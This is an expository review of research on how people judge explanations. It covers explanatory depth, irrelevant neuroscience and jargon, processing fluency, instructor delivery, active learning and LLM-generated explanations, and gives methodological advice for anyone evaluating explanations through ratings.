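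In the devices experiment, people's ratings of their own understanding fell about half as much after copying out a description of a bedroom as after explaining, even though the copying couldn't reveal gaps in their knowledge of devices such as zippers. In the mixed experiment, ratings of the explained item fell by only 0.06 of a point more than ratings in the copying group. Without such a group, researchers will attribute the whole fall to explaining, and many published experiments have not included one.

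Meyers and colleagues mention several reasons why ratings might fall when people merely answer the same question twice. People often give higher answers the first time they rate anything about themselves. They may also take the repeated question as a hint that they had exaggerated, or they may think harder the second time.

Regression to the mean is a less likely reason for the fall in average ratings. Unusually high or low scores tend to move towards the average on a second measurement, because chance helped to make them extreme. Suppose five people who would each normally rate themselves 4 happen to answer 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If you ask again, the person who said 6 will probably come down and the person who said 2 go up, so the average stays near 4. Regression can therefore explain why the people who start highest fall furthest, but not why the average falls, unless the researcher chose the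 people or the items because their first ratings were high.

Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, rejects regression to the mean for a different reason, that the fall in ratings lasts. When the 133 students came back after about a week, their ratings of the devices they had explained had risen only slightly. This is a weak argument, since a rating that was high by chance has no reason to become high again. More interestingly, the students also rated six new devices at the second visit, such as a humidifier and a vacuum cleaner, and these ratings started out about as low as those for the old devices, at 2.91 on average. Explaining some of the new devices then barely lowered their ratings.

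The students can't have discovered a gap in their knowledge of humidifiers by explaining can openers. They may have become more modest about devices in general, or they may have learned to use the scale more strictly, and it is hard to tell which from ratings alone. The new devices may also have been harder to understand, which can't be ruled out because no fresh group rated them for comparison.

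### Evidence that people do notice particular gaps

The fall in ratings seems to depend partly on how well a person explained the device, so it is probably not all general. In their 2023 experiment, Wilson and Marsh asked students how complete their explanations had been, and had assistants count the causal links in them, meaning places where one part acts on another. Students who thought their explanations were less complete lowered their ratings more, and so did students who had written fewer links.

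Wilson and Marsh (2024), in *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment*, then had students explain six of twelve devices and re-rate all twelve. The same two measures predicted the fall in ratings for the devices students had explained, but not for the other six, whose ratings fell further (roughly 0.9 of a point against 0.5). Wilson and Marsh suggest that people overgeneralise from failure, but the order of the tasks may be part of the reason for the larger fall. Students re-rated each explained device straight after explaining it, but re-rated the unexplained ones at the end, after struggling through six explanations.

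Meyers reaches a similar view in the thesis, after six experiments and an analysis of the explanations. He proposes that failing to explain an item draws people's attention to gaps in what they know about it, and for a while makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things. For the analysis, he used ChatGPT to grade the explanations and found that ratings fell more when people had explained an item worse than they expected, but only for that item.

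Some of that correlation may be automatic, because a first rating that is too high by chance inflates both the fall and the gap between expectation and performance. The two will therefore tend to rise together even if nobody notices anything. The counts of causal links don't have this problem, because the assistants made them without using the ratings, but they predict the fall less consistently. In the one-week experiment, the number of links no longer reliably predicted the fall once Wilson allowed for differences between students, whereas the students' own sense of completeness still did. So the second rating, though better informed than the first, seems to follow how people felt the attempt went more closely than what they wrote.

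A general loss of confidence lowers everybody's ratings and may bring the average closer to the truth, but it doesn't help anyone tell which topics they understand. Noticing a particular gap can help people rank the topics more accurately. In the mixed-topics experiment, people who explained how a speedometer works afterwards rated their understanding of speedometers higher, on average, and their understanding of the other five topics lower. Ratings showed the same pattern for people who explained how snow forms. A general loss of confidence can't produce that pattern, which suggests that at least some people learned something specific about what they knew.

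### What people take their ratings to mean

People who lower their rating of their own understanding after failing to explain something are withdrawing that rating, as in the withdrawal test, but after a real attempt to explain. This favours the evidential view, at least for felt understanding.

However, the experiments give this conclusion some support. Most of them teach people that a high rating means being able to explain, and anyone who accepts that definition has to lower their rating after explaining something poorly. In the first experiment by Meyers and colleagues, the instructions asked only how well people felt they understood each item, and the ratings still fell. But that experiment had no copying group, so some of the fall probably came from answering twice.

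In the standard procedure, people rate what they already know about a device but not how much they enjoyed learning it, so these findings don't settle any questions about satisfaction.

### When to ask for a rating, and what to ask first

The worst time to ask people how well they understand something is straight after the explanation, before they have tried to use it. It is better to ask after they have written down how the thing works, with each step leading to the next. If there isn't time for that, they can answer one diagnostic question instead, such as why the wrong key goes into a door lock but won't turn. In either case, they should work without the explanation in front of them, with the chat window closed if it came from a chatbot.

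The task should be about the same topic as the rating. Explaining how a zipper works will make people more cautious in rating their understanding of locks, but it won't show them whether they understand locks.

The wording of the question also matters. "How well do you understand locks?" may lead people to think about locking and unlocking doors, so it is clearer to ask "How well could you explain how the parts of a lock let the right key turn?" Examples of a poor, a middling and a thorough explanation of a different device help people agree on what a 1, a 4 and a 7 mean. People should see these examples before their first rating. Otherwise, their ratings may fall later only because they have worked out what the scale measures.

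If the same people hear two explanations and try to re-explain each one before rating it, their struggle with the first may lower their rating of the second. It is safer to randomly assign each person to one explanation and give everyone the same task before they rate it. If there are too few people for that, half of them should hear the explanations in the opposite order. Measuring how much the task itself lowers ratings also requires a group that spends the time on something irrelevant, such as copying out a description of a bedroom.

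If it matters whether people enjoyed the explanation, it is better to ask about that separately and before the task, since failing the task could make them think less of an explanation they had liked. It is also worth keeping what they write. If someone rates their understanding of the lock as 6 but their account goes straight from "you put the key in" to "the door opens", the account is better evidence of what they understand than the rating.

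## Irrelevant neuroscience and jargon

People can overrate their understanding of a zipper before anyone has explained it to them. An explainer can then raise their ratings further by adding material that sounds explanatory but explains nothing. Psychologists have closely studied two such additions: remarks about the brain, and technical vocabulary.

### The 2008 experiments

In 2008 Deena Skolnick Weisberg, Frank Keil and three colleagues published "The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations". They took 18 established findings in psychology and wrote two explanations of each, a good one that gave a reason and a circular one. They then made a second version of each explanation by adding an irrelevant remark about the brain.

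One of the findings was the curse of knowledge, in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The circular one was that people make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves, which restates the finding. The inserted remark cited brain scans and attributed the curse to "the frontal lobe brain circuitry known to be involved in self-knowledge".

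Nobody doubted that some part of the brain was involved, and knowing which part doesn't explain why people guess too high rather than too low. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, the remarks were irrelevant mainly because they restated in neuroscientific terms what was already in the description of the finding.

Three groups rated how satisfying the explanations were on a scale from −3 to 3, and *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. All three groups preferred good explanations to circular ones. Among 81 novices and 22 students taking a class in cognitive neuroscience, the brain remarks raised the ratings of circular explanations. Among 48 neuroscience experts, the remarks did not raise those ratings, and they lowered the ratings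 of good explanations. The student group was small, but its ratings give no sign that a class in cognitive neuroscience makes people less easily swayed by such remarks.

### Length, pictures and other sciences

The versions with neuroscience were also longer, and people tend to rate longer explanations higher. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, noticed that the versions also differed in grammar. In the plain circular version, the restatement came straight after "because", where it was easy to see that it explained nothing. In the version with neuroscience, the brain remark came after "because" and the restatement followed in a separate sentence, which might have kept readers from noticing the circularity.

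Fernandez-Duque and colleagues therefore moved the neuroscience into a separate sentence at the end. It still raised the ratings that 91 students gave by 0.88 on a 7-point scale, as much for good explanations as for circular ones. With another 90 students, it raised ratings by 0.48. An irrelevant sentence about social science, of similar length, raised ratings by only 0.18, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

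Padding may itself lower ratings by seeming off the point. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) dealt with this by also cutting the neuroscience versions down to the length of the plain ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34 and those without it 0.11. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12. Length and neuroscience independently added about a fifth of a point each, while being a good explanation added about 0.7.

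A fifth of a point is a small difference, but the same researchers also had 255 people directly compare a good explanation with a circular one. People generally picked the good one, except when only the circular one mentioned neuroscience. For anyone who collects choices between explanations, this result should be more worrying than the averages.

The effect of brain images has replicated less well than the effect of neuroscience wording. In 2008 David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that readers agreed more with a news article about detecting criminals by brain scan when an image of a brain appeared beside it. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the experiment ten times with 1,971 people. When they combined their results with the original data, the image raised agreement by 0.07 on a 4-point scale, compared with 0.26 in the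 original. They then ran five replications of the experiment with neuroscience wording, and the combined rise in satisfaction was 0.40 on a 7-point scale.

These two results don't quite rule out that pictures, like words, can persuade, because neither team tested a picture beside an explanation that didn't mention the brain. The news article was about brain scans, so its readers had met the neuroscience before they saw the picture. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues put brain images beside their irrelevant neuroscience sentences, where the images added just 0.05.

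It is less clear whether neuroscience is special. In a third experiment, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues used irrelevant sentences from genetics, physics, biochemistry and other "hard" sciences. These raised ratings 0.20 more than social science did, and neuroscience raised them a further 0.33. The researchers suggest that people regard the brain as the proper place to look for explanations of the mind. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor asked whether the effect extends beyond neuroscience. In later work they found that, in several sciences, people rated an explanation higher when it referred to a more basic science, even if the reference was irrelevant.

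Both accounts could be right about psychology, since neuroscience is the science one level below it, while physics is several levels below. But only the second account explains why an irrelevant remark about molecules, for example, should make an explanation in biology seem better.

Being good at reasoning doesn't seem to help people much in resisting irrelevant neuroscience. In the experiment with social science, students who did better on logic problems were better at telling good explanations from circular ones, but the neuroscience impressed them about as much as it did the other students.

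### After sixty experiments

*Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) combined the results of 60 experiments from 28 publications, excluding expert participants. On average, irrelevant neuroscience raised people's judgements of explanations by 0.25 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 60% of people who read the version with neuroscience would rate it above the average for the version without, compared with 50% if the neuroscience had no effect.

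The effect varies a lot between experiments. Bennett and McLaughlin estimated that in a new experiment it could lie anywhere from −0.22 to 0.72. The true average may also be somewhat below 0.25, because small experiments that found no effect seem to be missing from the published record. Of the four unpublished studies they could find, only one had a significant result.

The size of the effect depended partly on what the experimenters asked. It was larger when people rated their satisfaction or how well they understood the material than when they judged how convincing it was or gave a verdict as mock jurors. Bennett and McLaughlin had not planned this comparison, and the experiments on verdicts differ from the others in many ways besides the question, but the result is plausible. A juror has other reasons for a verdict, while someone rating their satisfaction has little to base the rating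 on except the feeling. Irrelevant neuroscience therefore most inflates the two ratings that an evaluator of explanations is most likely to collect, though Bennett and McLaughlin report that it doesn't change understanding when that is measured objectively.

**Conflicting classroom results.** Julia Fischer, one of the researchers on the 2024 replication, had been using the curse-of-knowledge explanations in a lecture for biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen since 2008. Each student rated one version, from −2 to 2. Across 887 students, the good explanation averaged 0.83 on its own and 0.28 with the brain remark, while the circular one averaged −0.04 on its own and 0.07 with the remark. In these classes, the neuroscience lowered the rating of the good explanation by about half a point and barely changed that of the circular one. The pattern became stable only after about 400 ratings,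 and results varied widely between single classes of fifty or sixty students.

Väth and colleagues ran a follow-up online with all 18 findings and 430 people, who ranged from some without a high-school diploma to professors of neuroscience. This time the brain remarks had their usual effect of raising ratings among people with less expertise, and the increase shrank as expertise grew. Experts rated circular explanations lower with the remarks than without them. But the curse-of-knowledge explanations produced much the same pattern online as they had in the lecture hall, so the earlier unusual result was probably due to that item and not to the Göttingen students. Overall, ratings varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations. An evaluator who tests only one explanation on one class could easily conclude that neuroscience puts people off.

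Even some people with years in academia gave 2 or 3 points out of 3 to explanations that only repeated the result.

### Jargon helps only the worst explanations

Irrelevant neuroscience often includes technical words, but its effect doesn't depend on them. In a third study by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, plain references to the brain worked as well as technical ones. To test technical words alone, Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 people, on topics such as why some candy gives off light when crushed.

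Their circular explanation of the candy was that crushing it can produce visible light. A second version *added* jargon, such as a remark that charged leptons (here, electrons) collide. A third *replaced* plain words with jargon, which kept the length the same. In further experiments they did the same to minimal explanations, which gave part of the mechanism, and to complete ones. The complete explanation of the candy was that crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, and that when this discharges, the material absorbs the released energy and emits it as visible light.

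The table shows how far jargon moved the average rating on a 7-point scale, compared with the version without it.

| | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

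The changes of a tenth of a point or less are too small to distinguish from chance. Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, but it either had no effect on how satisfying better explanations were or made them less satisfying. It never made an explanation easier to follow.

Without jargon, the average satisfaction ratings were 2.81 for circular explanations, 3.91 for minimal ones, which give half a mechanism, and 4.40 for complete ones. Adding jargon raised the rating of circular explanations to about 3.5, still below that of minimal explanations without jargon. Different people rated the three kinds, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that jargon does the most harm when readers have no better explanation to compare it with, which is usually the case when someone asks one question and gets one answer.

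### Gaps and what readers put in them

Cruz and Lombrozo think that laypeople can tell when a circular explanation is missing something. They also think that when a technical term appears in the right place, laypeople assume it supplies the missing part, even though they don't know what the term means. A complete explanation has no missing part for jargon to supply.

To test this, the researchers asked 1,014 people to what extent each explanation had gaps. Jargon made circular explanations seem less gappy, and had a smaller effect of the same kind on complete ones. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of jargon on satisfaction into a part that goes along with the change in perceived gaps and a part that doesn't. For circular explanations, the first part was 0.48 points and the second was 0.37. For complete explanations, they found no evidence of the first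 part.

Readers may have learned a little from the real terms, so the next experiment used meaningless, invented words. In an explanation of why food waste in landfills adds to greenhouse gases, "hydrolysis" became "dryholysis". The invented words still raised satisfaction, and this time perceived gaps accounted for the whole effect. In another version, 1,012 people read the explanations as social media posts. Each person rated only one explanation, and no question drew attention to the jargon. Invented words again raised satisfaction, by about 0.3 points, and perceived gaps again accounted for the whole increase.

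The invented words are strong evidence against the idea that readers understood the jargon. The mediation results are weaker evidence for gap-filling than they seem, because people gave both ratings of the same explanation within moments of each other. Someone who likes an explanation may also say it has few gaps, without having thought about gaps beforehand. In that case the two ratings would be correlated no matter why people liked the explanation.

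The results count against a rival account, that people rate explanations with jargon more highly because jargon makes the writer seem like an expert. Jargon made the writer seem more expert in both circular and complete explanations, but it didn't make the complete ones more satisfying.

This means that apparent expertise can't explain the whole effect, though it may explain part of it. Jargon raised the apparent expertise of circular explanations somewhat more than that of complete ones. Readers of a circular explanation had little to judge it by except its source, while readers of a complete one could also consider its mechanism. The two accounts also fit together, because someone who takes the writer for an expert has reason to assume that "acidogenesis" is there for a reason, and so that it fills the gap.

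Gap-filling doesn't easily explain everything in the neuroscience experiments either. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience increased the appeal of good explanations as much as that of circular ones. Readers might have sensed gaps in the good explanations too, since these were only a sentence or so long, but the minimal explanations had obvious gaps and jargon didn't help them. Unlike an unfamiliar word, a mention of the brain may give readers the impression that the explanation has reached a deeper cause.

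### What reduced the effect

If jargon works by hiding gaps in an explanation, then showing people the gaps should weaken its effect. Cruz and Lombrozo had 1,026 people rate an explanation, spend at least thirty seconds answering a question about it, and rate it again. Only the complete explanations contained the answer. Jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by about 0.95 points before the question and about 0.55 points after it.

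In the next experiment, 512 people read circular explanations and then wrote their own, and the advantage of jargon fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5. Ratings of the original explanations with jargon fell by 0.42 points, while ratings of the plain ones rose slightly, so a general loss of confidence can't explain the smaller advantage.

Before writing, the writers also expected other people to rate their explanations about 0.8 points higher on topics where they had read jargon. After writing, the difference was about 0.2 points. Among writers whose explanations passed a quality check, only 22% of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any jargon. New readers rated those explanations 0.92 points higher than explanations based on plain originals, but they did not rate the other 78% clearly higher. So readers who remember jargon can pass its effect on to others.

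Neither task removed the effect. About half of jargon's advantage remained after people directly encountered the gap, so asking a single follow-up question before the rating is useful but only a partial fix.

### When trusting the vocabulary is reasonable

Readers who rate jargon highly may have good reasons. Cruz and Lombrozo point out that nobody can check most of science personally, and that technical terms usually mean some community has the relevant knowledge. From a term, a reader can learn that a phenomenon has a known cause and is more complicated than it looks, and can then look the term up. In several of the experiments, jargon made people more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true, which is often the right thing to do.

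This is a good defence of the readers, and it would also defend their ratings if the ratings meant "somebody understands this". But the people who had read jargon also thought they could write better explanations themselves. Someone merely deferring to experts should think the experts could explain it, without becoming more confident in their own account.

The defence also depends on the words coming from people who know what they mean. This is usually true, and a reader who trusts "hydrolysis" in a textbook will seldom go wrong. But no expert uses "dryholysis", and it worked as well as "hydrolysis" did. The same problem arises whenever it is easier for an explainer to produce the vocabulary than to acquire the knowledge, whether the explainer is a supplement seller, a student bluffing in an essay, or a language model trained on people's choices.

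Even accurate technical terms can leave a reader unable to answer a practical question. Suppose a council official who wants to cut methane from a landfill has read that food waste undergoes "hydrolysis and acidogenesis". The official still can't say whether pumping air through the waste would help. Someone who has read the complete explanation can, because they have learned that bacteria turn the acids into methane where there is no oxygen. The jargon has done some good if the official hires an engineer, but harm if the official feels well enough informed to decide alone. The official could give the explanation a high satisfaction rating in either case.

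### Stripping and swapping

An evaluator can test whether a phrase is inflating an explanation's ratings by removing it and having people rate the explanation again. But this also shortens the text, so lower ratings might only show that people prefer longer explanations. A third version that replaces the phrase with something equally long and plainly useless helps rule this out. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues used social science as the replacement. A made-up word of similar length can replace a technical term.

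Someone who knows the subject first has to find the suspect phrases. For each one, they can ask whether a reader who believed it would predict or do anything differently from a reader who had never seen it. The frontal-lobe remark fails this test. The word "flapper" in an explanation of a toilet tank passes, because the explanation says what the flapper does, and a reader can use that to find a leak.

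The rest of the explanation should stay the same, including the order of the sentences. Otherwise the evaluator will repeat the 2008 experiments' problem with "because".

Raters should know about as much as the intended recipients, since experts may mark down phrases that impress everyone else. Each rater should see only one version of any explanation, chosen at random, because Bennett and McLaughlin found a larger effect when the same people saw material both with and without the neuroscience. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, the evaluator needs roughly 250 raters per version. With fewer raters, the evaluator should prepare many explanations and give each rater a different mixture of versions, which also keeps a single odd item, such as the one about the curse of knowledge, from skewing the results.

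Ratings alone can't show whether a phrase helps people understand an explanation or only makes them feel they do, because removing either kind of phrase may lower the ratings. Each person should also answer a question that requires understanding the mechanism, but only after rating the explanation, since the question would change the rating. For the landfill, the question could be whether pumping air through the waste would raise or lower the amount of methane.

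Suppose readers rate their satisfaction with the circular explanation at 3.6 when it includes "hydrolysis and acidogenesis", 2.9 without those words, and 3.5 with invented words. Suppose also that half of the readers of each version answer the question correctly, as they would by guessing. Then the words raised satisfaction by 0.7 points because they look technical. The evaluator can cut them or, better, replace them with an account of what the bacteria do.

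The check can also reveal the opposite case, a remark that improves understanding without raising ratings. Suppose the evaluator removes the remark that the bacteria make methane only without oxygen from the complete explanation. The average rating stays at 4.4, but the share of correct answers drops from 80% to 50%. An explainer who edited by ratings would have no reason to keep that remark.

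## Ease of reading and smooth delivery

People tend to give higher ratings to whatever is easy to take in, a quality psychologists call processing fluency. It depends on such things as how legible the print is, how smoothly a lecturer speaks and how well each sentence leads to the next. Jargon can be an exception, because it can make a poor explanation more satisfying even though it makes the explanation harder to follow.

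### How ease becomes a judgment

People can't directly observe how well they have learned something, so they rely on clues, such as how much effort it took to read or hear. This clue is often good, because material people know well is easy to take in. But material can also be easy to take in for other reasons, and people seldom work out which reason applies.

People draw different conclusions from ease of reading depending on the question they are answering. When they judge whether a statement is true, ease makes it seem truer. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate how true plausible statements seemed on three occasions, two weeks apart. The average rating of the statements that appeared every time rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a 7-point scale, while ratings of new statements hardly changed. The usual explanation is that a sentence is easier to read when we have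 read it before.

Familiarity can also make material seem inherently easy. *Fluency misattribution and auditory hindsight bias* (Bernstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which people heard clearly spoken words up to six times and later heard distorted recordings of them. Having heard the words before made the distorted versions easier to recognise, but people mistakenly attributed this ease to the recordings. A writer who has read a draft several times may overrate its clarity for the same reason.

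When people predict whether they will remember something, they take ease as a sign that they have learned it. In *Memory Predictions Are Influenced by Perceptual Information* (Rhodes and Castel, 2008), people studied words in different type sizes, such as 18 and 48 point, and predicted which they would recall. They predicted better recall for the larger words, but size had little effect on their recall. *Metacognitive illusions for auditory information* (Rhodes and Castel, 2009) found that the volume of spoken words also influenced predictions. *The Ease of Processing Heuristic and the Stability Bias* (Kornell, Rhodes and colleagues, 2011) varied both the type size and the number of times people would study each word. Type size changed only people's predictions, while extra study improved their recall but barely changed their predictions.

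Ease may not cause the type-size effect, since 18-point type is easily legible and people may just assume that big words are memorable. One reason to think it does is that the effect disappeared when the words alternated capital and small letters ("hElLo"), which makes them hard to read at any size (recounted in Blake and Castel, 2018). The effect also tends to disappear with longer sentences, so it may not matter much for explanations. Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* (2016) expresses doubt that such contrived differences harm real studying, and recommends looking at more realistic ones, such as how lecturers speak.

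### The same script, delivered well and badly

In 2013 the psychologist Shana Carpenter and three colleagues filmed an instructor twice giving the same scripted explanation of a scientific concept, which took about a minute. In one video she stood facing the camera and spoke confidently without notes. In the other she hunched over a desk, read from notes and stumbled over her words. Students who saw the smooth version rated her 4.2 out of 5 on average, and those who saw the halting version rated her 1.5. The first group predicted they would recall about twice as much as they did, while the second group's predictions were close to correct. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they recalled.

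*The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors* (Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues) used a 22-minute lecture with slides, because students hardly have time to get bored in a one-minute video. Only the voice of the unseen instructor varied. The three experiments had usable results from 70, 102 and 91 students, who took a 20-question test after a delay that differed between experiments.

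| Time before the test | Predicted score, smooth | Predicted score, halting | Actual score, smooth | Actual score, halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a minute | 62% | 62% | 66% | 65% |
| 10 minutes | 44% | 48% | 56% | 62% |
| A day | 63% | 57% | 60% | 52% |

Students again rated the smooth instructor as clearly more effective, but this time they did not predict significantly higher scores for themselves. Most said they based their predictions on the material or on their own ability. Among the 33 students in the last experiment who said they relied on the instructor, those who heard the smooth lecture were more overconfident, but there were only 12 of them. Delivery therefore seems to affect people's ratings of an explainer more than their judgments of what they have learned.

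The only significant difference in test scores was on the test after a day, and it favoured the smooth lecture. The first experiment can't rule out a similar benefit. With 35 students per group and scores that varied this much, the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from about 8 points in favour of the halting lecture to 10 points in favour of the smooth one. Still, most later studies found that delivery affects feelings more than learning. In *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students' Online Learning* (Witherby and Carpenter, 2022), 112 students watched the long lecture on their own computers. Those who heard the smooth version felt they had learned more but did no better on the test. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues found the same pattern in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*.

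Ratings of delivery can also be unfair to the explainer. Witherby and Carpenter describe a 2016 experiment by Sanchez and Khan in which students heard the same lecture from either a native English speaker or a speaker with a foreign accent. The students learned equally well from both but rated the native speaker as a more effective teacher.

In the most famous case, in 1973, Donald Naftulin and two colleagues hired an actor to give medical educators a lecture with almost no content. Introduced as "Dr. Myron L. Fox", an expert on game theory, he spoke for an hour with great authority, told irrelevant jokes and contradicted himself. Over 90% of the audience found the lecture interesting and well organised. But the audience did not take a test or hear a real expert for comparison, so the hoax shows only that a lecture with almost no content can get high ratings.

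### Learning more and feeling it less

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) varied what the students did, rather than how the instructor spoke, as the lecture experiments had. In the twelfth week of an introductory physics course at Harvard, the researchers randomly assigned students to two rooms for two classes. In the first class, on static equilibrium, instructor A had students work actively while instructor B lectured. In the second, on fluids, the instructors swapped methods, so each student experienced both. The researchers repeated the experiment in a second course, for a total of 149 students.

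Both classes used the same slides and handouts. In the lecture class, the instructor solved the example problems as smoothly as possible while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups, and then the instructor explained the same solution. After each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and took a 12-question test. The test's author had seen only a list of learning objectives, not the teaching materials.

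Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after active classes than after lectures, but their ratings of how much they had learned were 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average student in an active class scored higher than about two thirds of the students in a lecture but rated their own learning lower than about 70% of them did. A department that used these ratings to choose a teaching method would have chosen lectures, even though students scored lower after them.

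Ratings could still have ranked students within one classroom fairly well, so the students who felt they had learned the most had not necessarily learned the least. Ratings matched test scores more closely among students who already knew more physics.

Deslauriers and colleagues think that the smoothness of the lectures misled the students, and interviews with 17 of them partly support this. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed, and all but one found the lecture easier to follow and more enjoyable. But the two methods also differed in how much practice students got, so the experiment can't separate the effect of smoothness from the other effects of working in groups. The test also came straight after class, so it can't show how long the advantage of the active classes lasted.

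Students don't always feel that they learn less from active work. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* describes a randomised trial with a similar design in which medical students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. They had already finished a degree and a year of medical school, which may have made them better judges of their own learning. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* describes a survey that found a fairly small difference in the same direction as at Harvard. About 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little.

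### Hard print is not a cure

If ease can mislead people, making explanations harder on purpose might help. In 2007 Adam Alter and three colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. One asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. Students who read the puzzles in a faint, hard-to-read font solved an average of 2.45 of the three, and those who read normal print solved 1.90. The researchers proposed that the harder reading made people think more carefully.

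*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of 7,367 people. On average, people solved 1.42 puzzles in hard-to-read print and 1.43 in normal print. The original difference came entirely from one puzzle, which only 4 of the 20 students with normal print had solved. Half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students solved it, so those 20 had probably done unusually badly by chance. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) also found no benefit.

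Hard-to-read print doesn't seem to help people learn from texts either, although *Fortune favors the bold (and the italicized)* (Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan, 2011) reported that it did. *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes* (Xie, Zhou and Liu, 2018) combined the results of 25 articles covering 3,135 people. Material that was hard to read or hear barely changed recall (−0.01 standard deviations) or performance on new problems (0.03), but it lowered people's estimates of their own learning by 0.43 standard deviations and increased study time by 0.52. Readers of clear print therefore learned as much in less time, which is a good reason to use it, even if it leaves them a little too confident.

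Clear writing can also improve learning itself. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Katherine Rawson and John Dunlosky in which making a passage less coherent lowered readers' confidence and their memory of it. Ease of reading was a good guide to learning in that case because it came from how well the ideas fitted together.

Some kinds of difficulty do help people learn. People remember more in the long run if they spread out their study than if they cram, yet they often feel more confident after cramming. Spaced study and the Harvard group work both make people recall or work out the material itself. Hard-to-read print only makes them decipher the letters, which is probably why it does so little for learning.

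### Effort that feels good

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, report an experiment in which people preferred the feedback method that took the most work. They recruited 400 American adults who could not write an equation for the fencing around a field. Everyone practised on three problems and got one of four kinds of feedback after each attempt. The first group saw only the correct equation. The second also saw a general explanation of it. The third saw that explanation and, if they had made a mistake, a few sentences from a language model about the mistake. In the fourth, a language model acted as a Socratic tutor, asking questions to lead people to the answer instead of giving it.

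One problem was to fence a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing, leaving a 10-foot gap for a gate in one of the sides of length *x*. One participant left that whole side out of the equation. The tutor asked how much fencing the yard would need without a gate, and then how much of the side the gate took up. The participant then worked out the correct equation, 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500.

The table gives the average results. The test scores are for harder versions of the practice problems, and the ratings are on 6-point scales.

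| Feedback | Test score | Felt well prepared | Found feedback helpful | Found practice frustrating | Minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 3.80 | 4.18 | 3.13 | 6.8 |
| General explanation | 48% | 3.85 | 4.43 | 3.23 | 6.8 |
| Explanation of own error added | 42% | 4.14 | 4.77 | 3.05 | 7.3 |
| Socratic tutor | 54% | 4.67 | 5.03 | 2.53 | 13.3 |

People who used the Socratic tutor scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than those who only read explanations. They also found the session 0.38 standard deviations more interesting and 0.39 less frustrating. The researchers had predicted that the tutor would not improve learning and would make practice feel more burdensome.

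The evidence that people enjoyed the tutoring is stronger than the evidence that they learned more from it. The difference in scores only just reached statistical significance, and there was no reliable difference on two questions that went beyond the practised skills. The tutoring also took nearly twice as long, and the other groups might have caught up if they had spent the extra time on more problems. Among the other groups, the three that received some explanation rated their feedback as more helpful than the group that saw only the answer did, but they did not score reliably higher.

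The Harvard students and these adults may have felt differently about effort because their alternatives differed. At Harvard the alternative was a polished lecture in which nobody had to struggle, whereas all four fencing groups had to attempt the problems first. The tutor also helped people correct 64% of their mistakes, while 10 of the 17 students interviewed at Harvard had worried that their mistakes would go uncorrected. Among people with the tutor, those who corrected more of their mistakes were less frustrated. This pattern suggests that being left stuck bothers people more than effort does, although those who corrected more mistakes may have been better at the task.

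### Longer answers from language models

A language model can easily lengthen an explanation, and people tend to trust longer explanations more. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had models answer multiple-choice and trivia questions and then explain their answers, so some explanations argued for wrong answers. People read the explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

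The researchers measured how often people rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give a result of 50%. People who saw the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher about 60% of the time. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers, which people could not see, were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time.

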